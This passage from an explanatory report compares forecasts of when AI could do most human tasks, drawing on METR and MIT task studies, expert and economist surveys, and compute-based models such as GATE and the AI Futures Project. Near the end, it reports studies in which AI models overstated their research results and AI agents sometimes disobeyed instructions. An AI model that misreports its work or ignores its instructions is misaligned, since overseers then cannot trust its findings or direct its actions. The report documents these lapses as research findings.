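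They think the kind of task is a more likely reason. METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, tend to have a definite right answer, and one mistake can make the whole attempt fail. But an acceptable letter or training plan can take many forms. The researchers show mathematically that a curve will be steep if longer tasks contain many more steps that must all go right, and flat if they don't.

The format of the MIT test may matter even more. The slope for computing and mathematical occupations was only −0.29, so programming work doesn't in itself produce a steep curve. But in the MIT test, even a task that takes a person a week has to fit into a short description and an answer of at most 700 words. That leaves out much of what makes long work difficult, such as keeping track of files or discovering on the third day that an early assumption was wrong. Mertens and colleagues point out that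 the word limit could also hurt answers to long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. Most answers were well below the limit, though, so leaving out these difficulties probably matters more than limiting the length of answers.

The two curves would affect workers differently. Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern "crashing waves". People whose tasks take a day might see AI fail at nearly all of them, then succeed at most of them a few years later. In the flat pattern, called a "rising tide", AI improves gradually at almost everything. Workers get more warning, but they can't avoid competition from AI by moving to longer text-based tasks.

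With a slope of −1.08, METR's 131-day doubling time means that the odds of success on a given task grow roughly 2.5-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold in the MIT data. AI would go from 20% to 80% success on a task in about three years at METR's rate and about eight years at the MIT rate.

The two studies' doubling times can't be compared directly. The MIT data imply that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, compared with METR's 4.3 months. But in the MIT data, success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success greatly increases that length. If success rates fell as steeply as in METR's data, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

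### What the MIT projection assumes

The ratings depend heavily on the judgment of individual raters. There were about as many ratings as answers, so a typical answer was rated by only one person, and even GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A rater may also miss an invented fact in a fluent answer. The study used attention checks and replaced about 43% of the data first collected, which removes careless raters but doesn't stop careful ones from missing invented facts. The raters also didn't score any human work, so we don't know how often a colleague's first draft would have earned a 7.

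The sample also represents only part of most jobs, because it includes only work that a written answer can complete. AI did best in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, and worst in legal work, at 49.8%. The repair score might reflect tasks such as writing instructions for a customer, but it can't reflect the repairs themselves, so these results don't show that AI is better at repairing boilers than at practising law.

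The projection leaves out physical work, which limits how well it applies to "most tasks". The 11,768 tasks that passed the first filter make up 63% of O*NET's list. If AI succeeded at 93% of them and could do nothing else, it would complete about 58% of all tasks, counting each task equally. Even that figure is generous, because many of the 11,768 tasks are only partly text-based. The projection also leaves out the cost of using AI and the difficulty of giving it the information it needs.

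Finally, the projection holds only if the trend continues. Mertens and colleagues call it an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may both slow down. The newest model they tested dates from August 2025, so later models provide a test of the projection. The trend predicts a success rate of about 78% on 90-minute tasks by late 2026, but scores on other benchmarks have risen much faster than this trend. The best GDPval result rose from 47.6% to 74% between two models released about four months apart, a gain that would take more than three years if the odds of success grew by 42% a year. Better tools and training aimed at the tests may explain part of such gains, but probably not all of them.

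Progress may also have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly found that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check this finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

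The MIT projection is therefore an upper bound only if progress doesn't accelerate. If the odds of success have been growing twice as fast since late 2025, AI would reach a 93% success rate by early 2028 rather than in late 2030, as projected. If they grow half as fast, it would get there in about 2035.

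## What researchers, economists and forecasters expect

Survey respondents can account for factors that trends in test scores leave out, such as physical work, high costs or a shortage of chips. Their median dates for when machines will outperform people at their work range from 2030 to 2116. Much of that range comes from who answered and how the question was worded.

### The AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues answered the largest survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues report that 1,714 of them gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task, and 774 gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns every occupation. In the combined forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, while FAOL had a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

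| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) have been more than 60 years apart in every round of the survey, although the two questions are nearly equivalent. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that could explain a gap of 69 years only if they thought a major disruption very likely. It seems more important that respondents, before giving a date for FAOL, had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and say when that would happen. People who have just thought about the hardest case will probably give a later date than people who have been thinking about tasks in general.

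Some respondents may also have estimated when automation would be adopted, although both questions told them to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists can misread the definition in a published review, respondents hurrying through a questionnaire could have misread it too.

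A third method gave a date close to the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own field had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then assumed that pace would continue. The median field would get there in 19 years, or about 2042.

The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is harder to interpret. Both surveys also asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, and those forecasts moved only one year earlier on average. ChatGPT's success may have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their detailed expectations. But most of the tasks were already expected within about ten years, so their forecasts had much less room to move earlier.

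### Asking for a year or a probability

Half of the respondents estimated how likely a milestone was by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The other half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated the year for each. Grace and colleagues found that the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving was 34 years away (about 2057) with fixed years and 17 years away (about 2040) with fixed probabilities.

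The wording therefore affected the forecasts more than developments in AI between the 2022 and 2023 surveys did. But it can't account for the shift between the surveys, because each survey used both wordings, and even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

Nobody knows which wording gives the better answer. People who are unsure often avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, which would make HLMI by a distant year look less certain than it should. But asking for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI may suggest that such a year must come fairly soon.

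### What a single median hides

Grace and colleagues combined the answers by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaging the curves. The average can describe a view that nobody holds. If five researchers are sure HLMI will arrive before 2035 and five are sure it won't arrive until after 2100, the average shows a 50% chance that it will have arrived by any given year in between.

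Real answers are less extreme than this but still vary widely. The published confidence interval around the 2023 curve is narrow because the sample was large, not because researchers agreed. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range of individual responses and expresses very high confidence that this would be an improvement.

The same analysis recommends, with only moderate confidence, combining the HLMI and FAOL answers. A rough way to estimate the effect is to assume that the chance of FAOL rises in a straight line from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, which makes it about 15% in 2047. Averaging that with the 50% chance of HLMI gives about 33% for 2047, the best-known date in the survey.

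News reports can err in the opposite direction by quoting the early end of a range. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". That phrase could describe a 10% chance or a 60% chance. The 2023 survey would have supported a similar headline about HLMI, since it gives a 10% chance by 2027 as well, although its median date is 2047.

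AI researchers are also not trained forecasters, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, and may know little about plumbing or hospital administration. Their answers differ by background too. In all three rounds, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

### The LEAP panel's dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists by the panel's definition. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

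The 2050 date is often read as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. The overall chance by a given year is

overall chance = chance of AGI before 2100 × chance by that year if it arrives before 2100

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
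| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057. The calculation is approximate because the panel's medians for different questions may come from different people.

LEAP's median of 2057 is surprisingly late, ten years after the AI Impacts median of 2047. LEAP's definition should in most respects be easier to meet than HLMI, because it excludes robots and allows machines to fail at up to a tenth of tasks and to cost five times as much as people. Its panel also answered two and a half years later, after rapid progress. The two groups of respondents evidently differ in outlook, so the gap between their dates can't be attributed to the definitions alone.

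### The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon

Respondents to the same LEAP survey also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters expected 3.5 and the public expected 3. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

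The experts seem to have expected progress to return to its slower long-run rate. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days left in the year implies a doubling time of about 216 days, close to METR's long-run trend of 197 days for the 50% horizon. At the faster rate since 2023, with a doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have reached about 5.8 hours by the end of the year.

Their longer-range forecast implies an even sharper slowdown. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters expected it by 2028 and the public by 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so experts allowed at least three years for roughly the same proportional gain they expected in eight months of 2026. Naam's conversion of benchmark scores, described earlier, suggests that the best models passed eight hours by September 2026, although METR has not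 measured this directly.

### A vote share reported as a probability

In the first wave of the LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each one as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is different from the expected share of panelists who would choose that scenario.

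A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 77% will choose "moderate" should answer 23%, despite seeing no chance that "rapid" will win a majority. Someone who sees a 23% chance of a unanimous vote for "rapid" might give the same answer. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

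Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one included robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes and AI that can do about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. Respondents who expected much less progress than this still had to choose "slow". Calling an ambitious scenario slow may also have made the others seem more ordinary.

### Economists expect capable machines and ordinary growth

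Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios but asked respondents for the probability that each one would best match the world in 2030. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

Economists were no more sceptical about AI's abilities than AI experts. They gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% combined chance, compared with 62% among AI experts, 55% among superforecasters and 59% among the public. Economists gave rapid progress alone a 14% chance. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks without costing more, which is close to machines doing most paid tasks better and more cheaply than people. The 14% is not quite the probability of that outcome, though, because the world could match the rapid scenario better than the others and still lack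 some of the abilities it describes.

The same economists expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, only slightly faster than official forecasts of about 2%. In written reasons summarised by Karger and colleagues, many pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected an ageing population, trade conflicts or shortages of chips and electricity to hold growth back.

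Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist expected economic growth of only 3.5% in 2050 and a fall in labour force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) from 62.6% to 55%. AI would account for about half of that fall, or roughly ten million jobs. More than half of adults would still be working or looking for work 20 years after machines had surpassed people at most tasks. This implies that machines would not be used for all the tasks they could do, or that people would move to the tasks that remain.

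The economists were very unsure about growth in the rapid scenario, and their 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7% a year. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement over long-run economic outcomes came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive.

Persuading an economist that AI will improve quickly may change their growth forecast less than persuading them that capable AI transforms economies. Suppose growth is 2% under slow progress, 2.5% under moderate progress and 3.5% under rapid progress. With the economists' probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, average growth is about 2.4%. If the chance of rapid progress doubles to 28% and the chance of slow progress falls to 25%, the average rises to about 2.7%. If the probabilities stay the same but rapid progress brings growth of 7%, the average rises to about 2.9%.

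In forecasts made between June 16 and July 7, 2026, LEAP's experts were somewhat more optimistic about growth than the economists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gave a one in ten chance of at least 10%. The experts were a different group from the economists and were forecasting for all advanced economies, so the difference doesn't show that opinions changed during the year.

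### Forecasts of jobs

Employment forecasts depend on assumptions about what AI can do, how widely firms will use it and how many new jobs will appear. Official US projections show employment rising by about 3% over the next ten years. The median forecasts in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* show it rising 1% by 2027, then falling to 0.5% below its starting level in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. With about 160 million people in work, a 4% fall would mean about 6.4 million fewer jobs.

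Employers expect tasks to change more than forecasters expect jobs to change. In the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, more than 1,000 employers estimated that people did 47% of work tasks mainly on their own, machines did 22%, and the two did the rest together. They expected the three shares to be nearly equal by 2030. These estimates describe adoption rather than capability, and the managers who gave them may know little about how their staff divide up the work.

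The World Economic Forum's earlier surveys are a reason for caution about employers' forecasts. In 2018, employers expected machines to do more than half of existing work by 2025. In 2025, they reported that machines did 22%, though the survey's categories had changed since 2018.

### Groups and individuals with early dates

Half of the respondents to a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Most of them heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts, so they were probably more interested in fast AI progress than the average researcher. Epoch AI notes that 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less.

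Sources differ on what these respondents were forecasting. Epoch AI quotes the AI Impacts wording about "every task" and says it seems to include robotics. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the survey's HLMI as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. If respondents were considering only cognitive tasks, that could explain part of the 17-year gap between their median and the AI Impacts median, but if they included physical work, the gap comes mainly from differences in who answered.

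Well-known individuals rarely define their thresholds as carefully as surveys do. According to Karger and colleagues, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. This forecast is about unemployment rather than what AI can do, so it could be wrong even if AI could do most jobs by 2030. Even 10% unemployment would mean about ten million more people out of work than in November 2026. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected about 6% if AI progress is rapid.

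Sam Altman of OpenAI predicts that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear while wealth grows enormously. Karger and colleagues give no date for this prediction, and without one it is hard to see what could prove it wrong. Altman leads a company whose value depends partly on investors believing that AI will do a great deal of work. He also has access to unreleased models, so he may know things that outside forecasters don't.

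Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The forecast sets no limit on cost and doesn't necessarily include physical work, such as installing a boiler. Patel has no AI model to sell, but a striking change of mind attracts listeners.

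Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Patel published the same month. He also gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI research will speed itself up enough to produce AI better than any human expert. Mechanize would benefit if investors expected full automation soon, so Erdil has little commercial reason to name a late date.

Patel and Erdil could both be right, because AI could match the best experts in 2030 and robots could take another ten years to master physical work. According to Epoch AI, Erdil disagrees more fundamentally with Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Even if both expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, Lifland thinks the scores are a good guide to how close HLMI is, while Erdil thinks they are a much weaker one.

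### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He was forecasting feasibility, not adoption, and was still wrong by more than four decades. People often cite his prediction as a reason to distrust early dates. It is a fair warning about confident experts, but one famous failure can't show how often such forecasts are too early. People are also less likely to remember forecasts that turn out too cautious, because they are less entertaining.

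No one can yet check how accurate the surveys are on the main question, because none of their median dates for HLMI has passed. Old surveys are also hard to compare with new ones. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower threshold than doing every task better and more cheaply.

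Shorter forecasts can be checked. Epoch AI compared the AI Digest survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
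| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with one clear overestimate and two clear underestimates. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Forecasters were less accurate about revenue, expecting about half the actual figure, and about public concern, expecting about three times the actual level.

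Other groups expected much slower progress than occurred. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including some Todd made as a member of the LEAP panel. In August 2025, Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecasting a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also well above the average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

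Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. Todd reports that in another AI Impacts survey, of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although the result had not been formally validated by late October. In November, Anthropic's Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

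An early success doesn't by itself make a 60% forecast wrong. But if the chance was the same every year, the panel's forecast implied only about an 8% chance of success by the end of 2026, and Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. Good forecasters are sometimes surprised by this much, but these surprises came alongside underestimates of programming ability, time horizons and revenue, which suggests a general tendency to expect too little.

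Company leaders have a better record than their reputation suggests, according to Todd. Events they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario, has also held up well, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. By September, however, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had marked four of five settled predictions as missed, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

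These verdicts are partly compatible, because the ledger counts a prediction as a miss even if it comes true a few months late. It also draws on the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Neither record is a random sample, so neither can show exactly how optimistic company leaders are.

Forecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, but they were roughly right about the economy. Todd notes that most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now, though revenue at AI companies grew faster than they expected.

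Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks, but that alone does not justify moving every survey date earlier. The AI Futures Project suggests that, taken naively, the accurate benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey put the world roughly on track for HLMI in 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later. Epoch AI found that those expecting a later date did slightly better, by a margin that could be due to chance. Accuracy about next year's test scores therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's HLMI date. The two groups can agree about the scores and still disagree about how much work remains once AI has mastered the tests.

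## Dates from models of computing power and AI research

Forecasters can also estimate when machines will be able to do most tasks by modeling how the money, chips and research that go into AI affect the share of tasks machines can do each year. Unlike the reasoning behind a survey answer, a model's assumptions are visible, so anyone can change them and see how far the date moves. The most important assumptions are how much computing power the hardest tasks require and how much AI will speed up its own development.

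### Effective compute

The main input in these models is effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms:

effective compute = spending × hardware performance per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure computing in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which describes a model of AI and the world economy, estimates that a dollar's worth of AI chips could perform about 10^18 operations a year at the start of 2025. Chips worth $1 billion could perform 10^27 a year. If better algorithms later get the same results with a tenth of the operations, those chips would supply 10^28 effective operations a year.

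*GATE* cites studies in which the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months, which means algorithmic efficiency grew 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI found that computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly four- to sevenfold annual growth in effective compute, if training keeps the same share of computing capacity.

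### From the brain to the last 80% of tasks

In 2020, Cotra used the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. Cotra estimated that a brain performs about 10^24 operations in the first 30 years of life. *GATE* takes its central figure for automating all tasks, 10^36.5 operations, from the same work. This is about three trillion times the brain's 30-year total, and the plausible range runs from 10^33 to 10^41.

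A single threshold gives no warning of what happens on the way there. Davidson's 2023 model therefore asks how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100%. If the answer is 10,000 times as much (four factors of ten), the time needed depends on the growth rate:

years = log₁₀(gap) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

At tenfold growth a year, the gap closes in four years. At about threefold growth, it closes in about eight. The recent rates above would close it in five to six years. If the gap were smaller, machines would go quite suddenly from doing a fifth of the work to being able to do all of it.

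### GATE's investment loop

The GATE model adds an economy that pays for the computing. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. Developers use it to train AI that can do a larger share of tasks, and AI workers then raise economic output. Part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest so that people can consume as much as possible over time, giving less weight to consumption further in the future.

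With the default settings, machines can do 10% of tasks at the start, and this share doesn't rise until effective compute reaches about 10^30.6. From there to 10^36.5, the formula is

share of tasks = 10% + 90% × (log₁₀ C − 30.6) ÷ 5.9

In the model, each tenfold increase in the effective compute behind the best AI system adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks machines can do. Machines can do half of all tasks at an effective compute of about 10^33.2, which is 1/2,000 of the compute needed for all of them.

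Users choose the settings in *GATE*'s simulator, so it has no single official date. The table shows roughly what the settings imply. It starts from the largest training run at the beginning of 2025, about 5 × 10^25 operations, and assumes constant growth instead of simulating the loop.

| Effective compute for all tasks | Half of tasks, tenfold growth | All tasks, tenfold growth | Half of tasks, threefold growth | All tasks, threefold growth |
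|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | 2039 |
| 10^36.5 | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 | 2046 |
| 10^41 | 2035 | 2040 | 2046 | 2055 |

Changing either the growth rate or the computing requirement shifts the date when machines could do all tasks by about a decade or more. In the full model, reinvestment could make the dates earlier, and chip shortages could make them later.

Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI compute for longer on each task. At the default settings, this can replace up to 2.5 factors of ten in training, which would bring the tenfold-growth dates forward by two and a half years. But if a task calls for a training run ten times larger than any that exists, doing it with the present model takes 100 times as much computing. Machines might then be able to do the task, but not more cheaply than people, as HLMI requires.

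Even without this penalty, the hardest tasks are costly to automate at first. *GATE* assumes that replacing one worker takes about 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. At 2025 prices, replacing one worker on the hardest tasks would take $1 million of chips. About 30% of chips wear out each year, so the yearly cost would be roughly $300,000 before electricity. If hardware and algorithms kept improving at the model's starting rates, the same work would need about $54,000 of chips three years later. Under these assumptions, cost would not delay automation for long.

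GATE's main weakness for predicting when machines could do all tasks is that it ranks tasks only by how much computing they need. It doesn't distinguish office work from physical work, and a robot may lack good hands no matter how much computing went into its training.

### The AI Futures Project's automated coder

The AI Futures Project begins with a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project then models the time between that milestone and AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

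The first version of the model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. But nobody knows how long a horizon such an AI would need, or whether horizons will start growing faster than exponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says that changing a single parameter for this speed-up could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. The note uses eight parameters instead of the project's 33 and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

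The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two other methods. One extends the relationship between AI ability and the leading AI company's revenue, then guesses how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the number of times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In its simple form, it assumes that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a constant rate:

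months needed = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Here, u is the current uplift, U is the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder, and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, puts u at 2, U at 20 and d at 5. The table counts from mid-2026 and shows how the date changes if one of these estimates is wrong.

| Assumption | Months needed | Automated Coder |
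|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 | Summer 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 44 | Early 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | Autumn 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | Summer 2028 |

The present uplift matters most and is disputed. Anthropic's staff put it at 1.25 in one survey and at 4 in another about seven months later. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

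AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the later update brought the project's dates slightly closer. With another forecaster's settings, the full model gives a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. That forecaster judged the model overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no laws or agreements slowing it down.

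The AI Futures Project finds it encouraging that all three methods give similar dates. The agreement would be more convincing if the same people had not chosen the parameters for all three. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fit their existing views.

### When AI does the research

Both models allow AI to speed up the research that improves it. Whether progress then accelerates depends on a race between more research and harder problems. *GATE* describes algorithmic progress with a standard equation:

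growth rate of efficiency = θ × R^λ ÷ S^φ

R is the amount of research, S is algorithmic efficiency, and θ is a constant. λ measures how much extra research helps, and φ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

If AI does all the research, making algorithms ten times as efficient lets the same chips run ten times as many AI researchers. R therefore grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ − φ). With the model's estimates of 0.4 for human researchers' λ and 0.32 for φ, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes progress about 20% faster. If φ were 0.5 instead, the same gain would make progress about 21% slower. A modest error in either estimate can therefore turn an acceleration into a slowdown, and the 0.4 comes mainly from the history of Stockfish, a chess program.

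Forethought, a research organisation, leans towards expecting AI progress to accelerate. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, the first systems that fully automate AI development might create dramatically better ones within months, even without more chips. However, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives only about a 50% chance that better software alone can sustain accelerating progress, compared with about 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips.

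*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model. Research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a "singularity", the mathematical point at which growth becomes infinite. In practice, some physical limit would prevent growth from reaching that point.

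The six years start when AI takes over software research. If this happened in 2032, roughly the date METR's simple model gives, the singularity would come by 2038. The result depends most on how strong the loops are compared with the rising difficulty of research. Tasks that only people can do don't prevent the explosion in this model as long as automation advances fast enough.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, find a much smaller effect by 2030 because physical tasks such as laboratory work hold research back in their model. Faster innovation adds well under 1% to labour productivity, even if AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. They consider this a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek is an author of both papers, so the difference comes from their assumptions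 and time periods.

### Whether AI can do AI research

In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether AI can choose good experiments by giving 20 models and 24 human experts the same budgets on eight research problems. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so the scores reflect decisions about what to try and what to conclude, not programming skill. With 40 hours on a single AI chip, Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025; before then, it doubled every 14 months.

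The result supports the feedback assumption for one part of research. But the problems were given in advance, and their answers were easy to check. Most of the progress came from tuning existing methods rather than from new ideas.

AI has done much worse at inventing methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. That technique lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the improvement from the paper's technique after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their reports, which would be a serious fault in an automated researcher whose findings guide the next experiment.

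In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished conference submissions and had the original researchers review the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. The agents' records showed that they sometimes disobeyed instructions. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the reviewers may have preferred their own approach, but the study is closer to real research than a test with a fixed score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks limited to easily checked tasks have encouraged premature claims that AI is about to improve itself.

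AI can still speed up research a good deal before it can do all of it. If AI made 60% of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, research would go about 2.2 times as fast. This is close to the doubling in the pace of progress METR found at Anthropic, although more computing power could also explain part of that doubling. Even if AI did the 60% instantly, research would go at most 2.5 times as fast. The explosive scenarios therefore depend on AI also speeding up the remaining work, such as choosing problems and inventing methods, where the 2026 results are weakest.

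Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks in AI development and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings could show whether AI is automating the hard tasks too, though the ratings rest on judgement, like exposure scores for other occupations.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of the most capable systems for their own use. If they do, AI could be able to do most paid tasks well before ordinary employers can buy it.

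### Chips, power, money and time

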